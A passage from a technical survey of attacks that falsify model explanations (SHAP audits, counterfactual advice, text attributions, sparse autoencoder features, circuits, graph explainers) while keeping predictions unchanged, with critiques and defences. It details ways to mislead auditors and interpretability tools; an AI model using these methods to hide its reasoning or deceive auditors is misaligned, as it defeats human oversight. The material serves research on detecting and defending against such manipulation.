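The swaps change individual predictions, so this is not model manipulation in the usual sense. If the company acted on the shuffled scores, gender would have less influence on its decisions, and SHAP's lower attribution for gender would be correct. The attack is deceptive only if the company uses the original scores for decisions and shows the auditor the shuffled ones. An auditor could check for this by asking a sample of customers what decisions they received.

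### Cheaper advice for some applicants

A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, and auditors can compare how demanding this advice is for different groups. Many counterfactual explainers start from the applicant's record and improve it step by step, minimising

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′),

where x′ is the suggested record and d measures how much the applicant would have to change. The search can stop at a nearby solution or a distant one, depending on where it starts.

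In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to exploit the way a counterfactual search depends on its starting point. They learned the network's weights together with a small change δ to the applicant's record. When the search starts from the true record, it recommends similarly demanding changes to men and women, so the model passes the audit. If the model's owner first adds δ to a man's record, the search finds a much easier change for him to make. In one example, δ changes his age by half a year.

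The researchers tested four explainers on the Communities and Crime and German Credit datasets. Adding δ made the advised changes between 1.8 and 20 times smaller for the favoured group. In the most extreme case, the average size of the changes was about 35 for both groups without δ and 1.8 for the favoured group with it. The attack hid this disparity less completely with DiCE, a popular explainer that offers several counterfactuals. On Communities and Crime, the changes DiCE advised were already about 14% smaller for the favoured group before δ was added. According to the paper's introduction, the attack does not reduce accuracy, but the results show losses of up to 3.3 percentage points.

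Adding random noise to the starting point cut the largest advantage from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Limiting which features the search could change and using a smaller network also reduced the advantage, though the smaller network was less accurate. Baniecki and Biecek also describe counterfactual methods that search for advice that stays valid when the record changes slightly.

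A search guaranteed to find the shortest route, as measured by d, would be a stronger defence. The researchers measure the length of the easy route from the man's true record, so it was always open to him and the ordinary search missed it. An exact search would find it without δ, and the auditor would see the gap. This defence assumes that the model is simple enough to search exhaustively and that d reflects real effort. The attack assumes that the owner knows which explainer the auditor will use, and the researchers did not test it on decision trees or other types of model.

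### Explanations from a remote service

A customer who receives a decision online may get only one explanation, from a company that controls both the model and the explainer. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

In Le Merrer and Trédan's attack, a company uses a discriminatory model to make a decision about a customer, then builds a second model that uses only permitted features and gives that customer the same answer. The company explains the second model. With a decision tree, it can easily build this model by following the customer's path, deleting each question about a forbidden feature, and joining the remaining questions. The explanation contains no forbidden features and fits the customer's case, so the customer cannot detect the lie from a single explanation.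 Le Merrer and Trédan prove that this holds for any classifier.

More queries can expose a model that hides its use of forbidden features. If two people have the same permitted features but get different decisions, the model must be using a forbidden one. Any model that uses forbidden features has at least one such pair, but finding it may take many attempts. The researchers trained 30 neural networks on German Credit and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex/marital status, age, and foreign nationality. Replacing all four with another applicant's values changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only sex/marital status changed it in 0.27%.

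They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction in the first case, and 2,555 in the second. If the tests are independent, the same percentages give about 107 and 1,700. Baniecki and Biecek call the number of queries impractically large. That is fair for a single customer, but a regulator could easily send a few hundred, assuming that the service accepts invented profiles, doesn't recognise them and doesn't block the tester. In the three-feature example, changing r alone always changes the original model's output, but changes the altered model's output only when z differs from the real value of r.

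Lakkaraju and Bastani also created misleading explanations without changing the model, and tested whether people believed them.

### Tree ensembles and tabular foundation models

Companies often use tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost, for tabular data. A small change to an input usually leaves a tree's output exactly the same, so attacks that rely on gradients have no slope to follow. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows how this can make a model look safer than it is. In its tests on phishing and network intrusion classifiers, XGBoost scored about 0.98 on a robustness scale from 0 to 1 against an attack that estimates gradients, but about 0.36 against one that uses only the model's scores.

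The study also measured how much TreeSHAP explanations changed during the attacks. But the attacks were designed to change the predictions, and an explanation should change when the prediction does. The experiments by Laberge and colleagues did not change the models or their predictions, so they are more direct evidence that explanations of tree ensembles can be falsified.

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are a newer alternative. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. It uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels, without further training. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN's SHAP scores stayed aligned with the informative features when the researchers added irrelevant features or wrong labels, but this noise was not designed to mislead the explainer. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*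 (2026) tested deliberate attacks, including data poisoning, and TabPFN kept a higher average predictive score than XGBoost under all of them. The comparison did not cover explanations.

Explanations of these models might be easier for an attacker to influence in one respect, because the labelled rows are part of the input for every prediction. Whoever supplies those rows could alter both the prediction and its explanation without changing the model's weights.

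## Experiments on language models

The first attacks on text explanations targeted classifiers, which assign a passage one label, such as "positive" for a film review. The explanation scores each word by its contribution to that label. An attacker replaces a few words with near-synonyms to try to change the scores without changing the label.

### Word swaps against text classifiers

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, adapted TextFooler, an attack that *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced to change models' predictions. Their version, ExplainFooler, deletes each word in turn to find the ones that affect the prediction most. Starting with the most influential word, it tries up to 50 replacements from a set of word embeddings in which synonyms lie close together. A replacement must be the same part of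 speech, and the new sentence must stay close to the original according to a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence's meaning into a list of numbers. Among the sentences that the model still labels the same way, the attack picks the one whose explanation differs most from the original sentence's explanation.

In one example, the model DistilBERT classified "a sometimes tedious film" as negative with 98% confidence. Swapping three words produced "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stayed negative and the centre of the word scores moved by almost one word, but the model's confidence fell to 57%.

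The researchers attacked integrated gradients and LIME on three transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One was a version of BERT trained to resist TextFooler. The table shows the average rank correlation between the word scores before and after the attack, which replaced up to 10% of the words in sentences from film reviews. A correlation of 1 means that the ranking of the words did not change. For the "random" columns, the researchers picked among the candidate sentences at random.

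| Model | Integrated gradients: attack | Integrated gradients: random | LIME: attack | LIME: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| BERT trained against TextFooler | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The paper's main claim is that the correlation drops by over 20% when the attack replaces fewer than 10% of the words. Picking at random was enough to lower it by 19 to 28%, so the optimisation accounted for only the remaining drop of 0.15 to 0.20.

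Someone who looks only at the more important words might notice little difference. On the same reviews, the half of the words that integrated gradients ranked highest overlapped with the original top half by 75 to 77% after the attack and by 79 to 81% after random picks. The attack had a larger effect on news articles, where the overlap for the specially trained BERT was 48%, about what chance would give, compared with 79% after random picks.

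Training BERT to resist attacks on its predictions did not protect its explanations, which changed more than those of the other two models. Its explanations also changed more under random picks, so part of the problem is instability that occurs even without an attack.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, tested a wider range of models with a black-box attack called TextExplanationFooler. The attack blanks out each word to see how much the explanation changes, then tries 15 synonyms per word and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the label. They tested it on five datasets and six kinds of network, from small convolutional and recurrent networks to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The explanations they attacked included attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each word and which people often read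 as an explanation.

No network was significantly more robust than the others when the explainer was the gradient or integrated gradients. The attention weights of transformers seemed harder to change, although in BERT the later layers were more vulnerable than the earlier ones. Picking the best synonym mattered more than picking the best word to replace. Swaps designed for one model and explainer worked better on others than random swaps did, but much worse than a direct attack.

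### Searching through words instead of following a gradient

The step-by-step attack used on images does not carry over to text, because small steps lead to embeddings that match no word. *Noiser* (2025) adds that even small changes to embeddings can move a text outside the range of inputs the model was trained on, which makes its predictions unstable. It computes explanations by adding noise to the embeddings, which it keeps small enough to preserve the prediction.

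An attacker therefore has to search through actual words, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Replacing 15 words of a 100-word text, with 15 candidates for each, allows more than 400 quadrillion versions. TextExplanationFooler chooses replacements one word at a time, so it needs only about 325 explanations, 100 to rank the words and 225 to try the candidates. However, it can miss replacements that work only in combination.

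The attacker can still use gradients to choose which tokens to try, then run the model on those candidates and keep the best. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that texts produced this way tend to be nonsensical. Texts made with swaps from a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks, were much more readable and still fooled the models under attack.

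### When a swap changes the right explanation

Text has no equivalent of the pixel limit that keeps an altered photograph looking the same. Ivankay and colleagues listed the most common swaps that their attack made, and some were not close synonyms. In news articles it replaced "reuters" with "goldman", and in film reviews it replaced "movie" with "cinematographic". In another case, it changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton" in a text about Romanians offering him a site for a military base. The label was still world news, and the correlation between the explanations before and after the change was −0.07. But the new text is about a different person, so a different explanation may be correct.

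Replacing a word with a perfect synonym can change the correct explanation. Suppose a model scores a review by adding fixed weights of −1 for "sometimes", −4 for "tedious", −2 for "film" and −5 for "flick". For "sometimes tedious film", the words in order of importance are "tedious", "film", "sometimes". Replacing "film" with "flick" puts "flick" first and "tedious" second, which lowers the rank correlation with the original order from 1 to 0.5. Both explanations are correct, and the flaw is in the model, which gives two synonyms very different weights.

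ExplainFooler makes this more likely by starting with the words that matter most to the prediction. A fairer test would compare only the words that appear in both versions. In the example, "sometimes" and "tedious" keep their scores, so the test would find no manipulation. In a real network, words interact, so even the shared words' scores can change for good reason. To check, the experimenter can delete the words that the new explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction weakens. If it does, the explanation is probably accurate, and the swap changed what the model relied on.

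Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, improved the swaps themselves. Their attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, gets its candidates from a masked language model, which takes the context into account. The older attack had turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key". The new one wrote "hit the delete key", and the correlation with the original explanation fell to −0.05, compared with 0.6 for the older attack. The researchers also proposed a score that gives credit for a large effect from a small change:

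k = (distance between the explanations) / (distance between the texts).

The new attack scored 30 to 50% higher than the old one for most models and datasets when a sentence encoder measured the distance between texts.

This score depends on the encoder detecting changes in meaning, which it sometimes fails to do. One sports headline was changed from "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers". Ben is Ben Roethlisberger, who was the Steelers' quarterback, so the new headline has him playing against his own team. The encoder still gave the two texts a similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

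In the TextFooler study, people checked whether altered texts were grammatical and kept their meaning. Sinha and colleagues, like both groups led by Ivankay, relied on automatic measures such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. In the attacks on DistilBERT, the average perplexity of the film-review sentences rose from 131 to about 286, a sign that many no longer read naturally.

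### Tampering with the classifier

An attacker who changes the model can leave the text alone, so there is no risk of altering its meaning. Jain and Wallace found that, for individual inputs, very different attention weights could leave a trained model's output almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to produce different attention weights with similar outputs. Junlin Wang and colleagues combined the original model with a second one to alter its gradients.

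In *Tamp-X*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2022) tampered with the activations inside classifiers that already resisted attacks on their predictions. The tampered and original classifiers almost always gave the same output, but their explanations differed significantly for both backpropagation-based and perturbation-based methods. Two of the three measures, cosine similarity and the size of the explanation vectors, show only that explanations differ. The third, descriptive accuracy, measures how much worse the predictions get when the features an explanation ranks highest are removed, so it gives some evidence of whether the explanation is wrong.

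Ali and colleagues also found that the tampered classifiers that were hardest to explain were harder to attack in the ordinary way. A dishonest developer could therefore present the tampering as a security measure.

### From one label to a written answer

A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so an experimenter can't just check that the label is unchanged, as with a classifier. An altered prompt may produce an answer that is worded differently but reaches the same decision, or one that reaches the opposite decision with only a few words changed.

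Researchers also explain language models in several competing ways. They can score each prompt token by its influence on the output, ask the model to state its reasons, or use interpretability tools to find features and circuits. An attack on one method may not affect the others, so results for one are weak evidence about the rest.

### Scores for the tokens of a prompt

Attribution methods need a single number to explain. For a written answer, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the log-probability of the whole sequence. If x is the prompt and y is an answer of n tokens, this is

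S(x, y) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to n.

Each term is the log-probability of one token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A gradient-based or perturbation-based method can then score each token of the prompt by its effect on S.

An attacker would look for a prompt x′ that produces the same answer but different scores. If the answer changes to y′, comparing the two explanations means little. The experimenter can compute S(x′, y), the scores for the old answer, but these explain an answer the model might no longer give.

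An attacker might also exploit long answers. If a model writes a 200-token letter refusing a loan, the word "refused" contributes only one of the 200 terms in S, and most of the others concern greetings, grammar and tone. Altering the letter's style might therefore change the scores considerably, even though the reasons for the refusal stay the same. Scoring the prompt only for its effect on the decisive words would avoid this, but someone has to choose those words.

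*Decomposed Trust* (2025) compared attributions on clean and adversarial text, but it scored the model's layers instead of the words in the prompt. Each layer's score is the size of its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, and the change in this score shows which layers an attack affects most. The adversarial texts came from AdvGLUE++, a benchmark built to cause wrong predictions, so the experiment helps locate weaknesses in the model but does not test whether someone can falsify its explanations.

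The word-swap attacks could be adapted to prompts. TextExplanationFooler needs access only to a model's outputs and explanations, and S would be the number that the explanations account for. Each trial would take more work, because the experimenter has to compute attributions over a whole answer and check that the answer hasn't changed.

### Reasons that the model writes itself

Chatbots can also explain an answer in ordinary language. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes three ways to interfere with these explanations when the answer is wrong. The attacker can write a prompt that elicits a persuasive but misleading justification, fine-tune the model or poison its training data, or take over the software between the model and the user and rewrite the text. In the notation used for other data types, these attacks change the input x, the model f and the explainer g, respectively.

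The third route is the simplest, because the attacker doesn't change the model's computation or search for clever inputs. In one scenario, a financial assistant displays its explanations on a web page, and the attacker can rewrite the explanation text but not the model's token scores. The researchers limit the attacker to grammatical explanations that fit the context, and study whether people then accept wrong answers. An earlier paper, *Black Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and its Natural Language* (2023), changed written explanations through the input to a model that describes activities in images.

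*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses adversarial inputs to test how well a model can predict its own behaviour. A language model edits a problem, for example by adding an instruction, to mislead an outside observer about whether the tested model's answer will change. This makes the test harder to pass by guessing from the text. The method is not an explanation-only attack, because in some cases the answer is supposed to change.

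Other researchers test whether models' written explanations are faithful without involving an attacker. One way is to use counterfactual self-explanations, in which the model edits the input in a way that it says would change its answer. The experimenter then submits the edited input to see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often produced edits that changed their decisions. Asking for a rationale first made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked as important, but less faithful. A prompt can therefore make an explanation more convincing but less accurate by accident, and an attacker could presumably do the same on purpose.

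The result also depends on what else is in the conversation. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), one model's edits changed its answer 62% of the time when it saw only the edited text, and 99% of the time when the earlier instructions were still in the conversation. In the second case, the model may have been following the request to reach a different answer. For another model, keeping the instructions lowered the rate from 45% to 18%. An attack study that let the context vary could mistake an effect like this for manipulation.

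### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal activations are hard to read directly, because each number contributes to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation h as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc), and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first step finds the active features, and the second uses them to compute ĥ, an approximation of the original activation. The function φ sets most features to zero, for example by keeping only the largest. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the active features work as a list of the concepts present in an input.

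In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked these lists by changing one token. They adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a method developed to find prompts that elicit harmful output. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to pick 300 promising tokens for a position, tries 100 or 200 candidate texts and keeps the best. The attacker needs the weights of both the language model and the autoencoder.

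The list of active features changes in jumps, so it provides no usable gradient. Li and colleagues therefore computed gradients from the feature values before φ removes most of them, then judged each candidate by the resulting list. The image attacks handled ReLU in a similar way.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the end, where the model has to summarise what came before. For the larger Gemma model on a set of harmful requests, changing one token left 20 to 30% of the original top features in place. A second version of the attack steered the features towards those of an unrelated sentence. The two sentences initially shared less than 30% of their top features, and the attack nearly doubled that share.

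They also tried to switch single features on or off, and succeeded with more than 60% of the features they selected. The success rate for switching features off was about 90%. The attack consistently failed to activate the features with the lowest values, probably because many of them never activate for any text.

For comparison, another language model replaced one word with a synonym that was not chosen to mislead. Between 66% and 73% of the top features stayed on the list, depending on the model and autoencoder. The optimised token therefore removes many more features than ordinary rewording does, though rewording alone removes about 30%. Synonyms never switched any of the selected features on or off, but that test used only the most and least active features, some of which may be permanently on or off.

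It is harder to tell whether the attack produces a false explanation or correctly explains a different text. Li and colleagues assume that the change in meaning is roughly proportional to the number of changed tokens. This often fails, since adding "not" changes only one token but can reverse a sentence's meaning. The optimised token also doesn't have to be a synonym, so some of the new features may describe it correctly.

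To check, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the language model's activations. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. But a request can remain harmful while its subject changes. The researchers also read the model's own summaries of the original and altered texts, which sometimes differed but rarely mentioned the new token. These checks suggest that the attacks preserved the broad meaning, but the checks don't hold the output fixed as the attacks on classifiers do.

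Attacks designed for one language model still affected the features of other models, but much less. Li and colleagues also attacked features with clear, published labels and switched them off.

Two studies without an attacker suggest why the lists might be so easy to change. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examined autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of top features. Changing "favorite color" to "most cherished color" in a news sentence moved one feature from 128th place to 205th, which dropped it off the list. A fixed cut-off can therefore make a modest change in a feature's strength look as if a concept has disappeared.

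*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used for training. Some features were unstable, appearing in one autoencoder but not another. These often responded to spelling, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often reflected how words function in context. Stable features were also about 4.5 times as likely to have descriptions that perfectly predicted their behaviour on new text. An attack that disturbs mostly unstable features would be less worrying than one that removes a stable feature, so experiments should report the effects on each type separately.

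### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce some behaviour, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. To find one, researchers run the model on prompts that show the behaviour and remove the connections that have little effect on it. The result depends on the prompts, so whoever chooses them can influence the explanation, just as a company can influence a SHAP audit by picking the rows.

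*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which the circuits found by one method changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. After the researchers reworded the instructions for one task, the new circuit in Qwen2.5-7B shared 74.9% of its connections with the old one. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65 to 70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%.

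These results are compatible. *Certified Circuits* interprets the changes as a sign of high variance in the method, and the comparison in the second study suggests that ordinary sampling causes as much variation as rewording. An attack would count as manipulation only if its effect exceeded that variation.

Circuits can also be more stable than the features within them. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. When the sentences used new places and objects, the model's preference for the right name fell only from 3.73 to 3.47, and the most important attention heads (the units that move information between words) played essentially the same role. Single features were less consistent, as switching them off had a larger effect than before for some names and a smaller effect for others.

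None of these rewordings was designed to mislead. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) did use adversarial prompts in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, but they compared these with harmless prompts that contained different requests, so the internal explanations ought to differ.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a formal guarantee. It calls a circuit C robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's output for every input z in a chosen region:

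‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

Here f_G is the full network, and f_C is the same network with everything outside the circuit set to fixed values. The region consists of small balls around known inputs. For text, those balls would lie in embedding space, and if a ball were too small to contain a second word, the guarantee would not cover swapping one word for another. The guarantee applies to a circuit that researchers have already found, while *Certified Circuits* addresses the risk that a different set of prompts would have produced a different circuit.

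### Designing an attack on a current model

None of these experiments on generative models both steers the explanation towards a chosen falsehood while keeping the output fixed and compares the effect with that of ordinary rewording. The autoencoder attacks come closest, but they were tested on models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. For a convincing test on a current model, the experimenter would need to know the right explanation.

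One option is to use invented loan applications that the model must approve or reject. The experimenter first changes one fact at a time to find cases where only income affects the decision. The attacker then tries to make the model's explanation attribute the decision to something else, such as the applicant's address, without changing the decision. Because the address had no effect, an explanation citing it would be false rather than just different.

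The model should give its decision before its reasons. If the reasons come first, the model predicts the decision partly from them, so altering the reasons can alter the decision. Because answers vary from run to run, the experimenter should also run both prompts many times and check that the model approves the loan equally often. For attribution over the prompt, the limit could apply to S. If S changes by no more than 0.1, the probability of that exact answer changes by at most about 10%.

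Two explanations can give the same reason in different words, so counting shared words would exaggerate the attack's success. A sentence encoder can understate it, as the Steelers headline shows. Comparing the facts that each explanation presents as decisive would be more informative. The experimenter could also ask the model for a counterfactual and then test it. If the explanation is that a new address would have secured the loan, but the model still rejects the application with the new address, the explanation is wrong. This test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of similarity.

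The attacker's access should match a real situation. A loan applicant can change a few words in a letter and perhaps submit it several times. A developer can retrain the model, and someone who controls the website can replace its explanations. An attack that uses gradients from an open model would be relevant to an applicant only if the altered letter also worked on the lender's system. For each kind of access, a study should report how many tokens the attack changed and how many queries it used. It should also give results for random paraphrases that change as many tokens and for repeated runs of the original prompt.

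People still have to check the texts. Readers who don't know which letter is the original could judge whether both contain the same facts and whether either looks odd. A separate group, who haven't seen the letters, could judge whether the explanations give different reasons. The groups need to be separate because someone who has noticed a strange word in a letter may look for its effects in the explanation.

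## Experiments on graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the users and friendships of a social network. In each layer, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node's representation reflects the nodes up to two steps away. The network can then label single nodes, for example by flagging an account as malicious. It can also pool the node representations to label the whole graph, for example by predicting whether a molecule causes mutations.

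As with word swaps, adding or removing an edge may change the right explanation as well as the reported one.

### How explainers pick edges

*GNNExplainer* (2019) describes an explanation method that works on any graph network without retraining it. The method gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, where a low value weakens the edge, and adjusts these values by gradient descent to minimise

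L(M) = prediction loss on the masked graph + penalty on the mask.

The prediction loss is low when the model still predicts the original label from the masked graph, and the penalty discourages masks that keep every edge. The k edges with the highest mask values form the explanation. PGExplainer minimises a similar loss, but it trains a separate neural network to produce masks for many predictions instead of optimising a new mask for each one.

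Both are perturbation-based methods, but unlike LIME and SHAP, they learn using gradients, so an attacker can simulate the learning and work out which edits would change its result.

### Changing the explanation but not the label

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adapts explanation-only attacks from images to graphs. In its example, a network flags a Facebook account as malicious because of its links to other malicious accounts. An attacker then links the account to ordinary users. The label stays the same, but the explainer now attributes it to the ordinary users, and a moderator may flag them too.

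The attacker has the graph, the graph network and the original explanatory edges, and knows which loss the explainer minimises, but not its mask values or internal parameters. The altered graph has to meet four conditions:

- It keeps all the original explanatory edges, since otherwise the attacker could simply delete them.
- It differs from the original by at most ξ edges.
- Its nodes have almost the same distribution of degrees (numbers of edges), according to a statistical test.
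- The network still gives it the correct label.

The degree test makes the edits harder to spot, but it can't tell whether an altered molecule could exist.

A small graph shows how to measure the attack's effect. Suppose a simplified network flags an account when the average suspicion score of its neighbours is above 2. Account A has neighbours B, C and D, with scores of 4, 3 and 0. The average is 2.33, so the network flags A, and an explainer with k = 2 returns the edges A–B and A–C. An attacker then links A to E, which has a score of 9. The average rises to 4, the network still flags A, and the explanation becomes A–E and A–B. One of the two original explanatory edges has dropped out, so the share changed is

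(2 − 1) / 2 = 50%.

Li and colleagues call this measure the "overlap ratio", although it is 0 when the explanations match and 1 when they have nothing in common.

They argue that finding the best edits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof describes a special case that works like the knapsack problem, a well-known NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each missing edge is an item. Its value is the number of original edges that adding it would push out of the explanation, and its weight is how much adding it would lower the network's score for the correct label. The weight limit is how far that score can fall before the predicted label changes.

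However, the proof doesn't establish that the general problem is NP-hard, because the special case it relies on can be solved quickly. The values in that knapsack add up to at most k, so a standard method can find the lightest selection for each total from 0 to k. The general problem may still be NP-hard, but this hardly matters for very small budgets, because a researcher could try every possible attack. A 30-node molecule has 435 pairs of nodes and about 94,000 ways to change two pairs. Trying them all would also show how close a faster attack comes to the best one.

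Li and colleagues propose two faster attacks. The loss-based attack learns its own masks to identify existing edges that support the label as candidates for deletion and missing edges that would count against it as candidates for addition. The attacker tries each way of dividing the budget between deletions and additions and discards any graph that breaks a condition. They then run the explainer on the remaining graphs and keep the one whose explanation changed most.

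The deduction-based attack also estimates how strongly the explainer will favour the original edges. An explainer raises a mask value when doing so lowers the loss, so the attack calculates

benefit = average of [L with the original edges at 0 − L with them at βᵢ],

where the βᵢ are four values from 0.7 to 1 by default. It then looks for edits that reduce this benefit. The calculation assumes that all the original explanatory edges have the same mask value at each step. A real explainer wouldn't behave this way, but the assumption lets the attacker do without the real values.

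### What a few edges can change

Li and colleagues tested the attacks on three artificial and three real datasets. The table shows the average share of explanatory edges that changed on two of the real datasets. OGBN-Products is a network of products that Amazon customers bought together. The task was to label single products, and the attacker could change 10 edges. MUTAG is a collection of molecules. The task was to label whole graphs, and the attacker could change two edges. The random edits were limited to the same number of edges and met the same conditions.

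| Explainer | OGBN-Products: random edits | OGBN-Products: deduction-based attack | MUTAG: random edits | MUTAG: deduction-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 21.1% | 42.2% | 34.6% | 64.8% |
| PGExplainer | 7.7% | 36.1% | 44.7% | 64.8% |
| GSAT | 11.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% | 69.9% |

The paper's claim that two edges can change 70% of an explanation comes from GSAT on MUTAG. For the other two explainers on MUTAG, the attack changed explanations by only 20 to 30 percentage points more than random edits did. Some of that difference may come from the attack's last step, where the attacker picks the best of up to three altered graphs.

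The attack had a clearer advantage over random edits on Tree-Cycle, an artificial graph made by attaching six-node rings to a binary tree. It changed 47.9% of the edges in PGExplainer's explanations, compared with 5.3% for random edits. On Reddit-Binary, where each graph represents a discussion thread, two edits changed 57.4% of GSAT's ten explanatory edges, compared with 26.8% for random edits. Two new edges can replace at most two of the ten, so most of the replacements were edges already in the graph.

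Some explainers produce different explanations even when the graph is unchanged. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times on the same inputs. On average, 37% to 77% of the explanatory edges differed between two runs, depending on the dataset. The 2024 paper describes GNNExplainer's learning process as deterministic, which would remove this source of variation. An attack on a randomly initialised version would need to be compared with reruns on the unedited graph.

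The attacks also affected four explainers that they had not targeted, including SA, which uses gradients, and GraphSVX, which is based on Shapley values. The deduction-based attack changed between 25% and 55% of the explanatory edges, while random edits changed between 3% and 25%.

An attacker who doesn't know the explainer's loss can substitute a generic one. Li and colleagues report that this still beats the simpler attacks, but their figures include an exception for PGExplainer on MUTAG. The generic loss changed 49.0% of the explanation there, while deleting the highest-scoring edges outside the explanation changed 55.6%, although that method requires the mask values.

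### An attack with full access

At about the same time, Li, Geisler and colleagues developed a white-box attack called GXAttack in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024). It gives every possible edge change a probability and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent to move PGExplainer's mask away from the original while keeping the network's prediction stable. It then samples the actual edits from the adjusted probabilities. This lets the attacker use gradients even though each edge in the final graph must be either present or absent.

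To measure whether explanations became wrong and not just different, the researchers used seven artificial datasets in which each node's label depends on a planted shape, such as a house. They compared the explanation with that shape using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. In the example with account A, the explanations before and after the attack contain three distinct edges in total and share one, so their Jaccard index is 1/3.

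On average, GXAttack changed between three and seven edges and lowered PGExplainer's accuracy by 0.09 to 0.27. At most 0.2% of labels changed. On the dataset with the largest drop, accuracy fell from 0.64 to 0.38. The altered graphs also misled explainers that the attack had not targeted. In one run on the same dataset, GNNExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

The comparisons with random changes are less convincing. Flipping 15 random edges had almost no effect on accuracy, but most of those edges were probably too far from the target node to matter. Rewiring 16 edges near the target lowered accuracy by 0.29 to 0.60, but it also changed 16% to 27% of the labels. Neither comparison used the same number of edits in the same neighbourhood as the attack.

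An explainer that picks edges at random cannot be misled, yet its accuracy also fell on the attacked graphs, by 21% to 44% of its original value across six datasets. PGExplainer's accuracy fell by 30% to 46%. The attacker can delete edges of the planted shape or add edges around it, and either change makes the shape harder to pick out even by chance. Much of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from changes to the graph rather than from fooling the explainer.

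### Hiding the edges that changed the label

An earlier attack changes the prediction and tries to hide how it did so. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, first showed that GNNExplainer can help an inspector find malicious edges. An explainer should rank a false edge as important if that edge causes a wrong label, and GNNExplainer often did.

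Their attack, GEAttack, adds edges to a target node to minimise

loss for the attacker's chosen label + λ × the mask values of the added edges.

The attack simulates several steps of GNNExplainer's learning process before choosing each edge, in order to predict the mask values. The attacker has full access to the network and may add at most as many edges as the target node already has.

GEAttack produced the chosen label for every target node on the scientific citation networks Citeseer and Cora and on a third dataset, ACM. The table compares it with a gradient attack that ignores the explainer. The ranking score is higher when the added edges appear nearer the top of the explanation.

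| Dataset | Added edges in the explanation: ordinary attack | Added edges in the explanation: GEAttack | Ranking score: ordinary attack | Ranking score: GEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 74.6% | 64.1% | 46.6 | 36.1 |
| Cora | 72.8% | 65.0% | 43.4 | 35.6 |
| ACM | 38.3% | 38.1% | 38.2 | 24.4 |

On the citation networks, the explanation still contained almost two thirds of the adversarial edges, although Fan and colleagues describe them as much harder to detect. GEAttack mainly moved them down the ranking. An inspector might miss them by checking only the top few edges, but would probably find some by checking the whole explanation.

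### A guarantee from voting

Li, Pang and colleagues responded to their own attack with XGNNCert, which guarantees that part of an explanation survives any small set of edits. It works as follows:

1. A hash function assigns every possible edge, whether or not it exists, to one of T groups. The default is T = 70.
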